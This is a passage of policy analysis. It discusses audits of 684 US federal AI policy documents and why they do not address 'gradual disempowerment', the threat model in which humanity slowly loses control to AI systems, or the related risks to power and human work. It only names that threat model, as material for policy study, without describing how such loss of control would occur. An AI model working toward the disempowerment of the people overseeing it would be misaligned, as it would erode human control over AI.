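The audits can't show how seriously federal policymakers have considered gradual disempowerment itself. Kulveit and colleagues' paper came out only about a year before the end of the period that Hung and colleagues studied, so most of the 684 documents are probably older than the argument in this form, which explains why they don't name it. But earlier lists of AI risks had already included power and human work, so the paper's date doesn't explain the lack of measures on them. The case for acting on these two is also less speculative, because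 it doesn't require believing that all of humanity will lose control.
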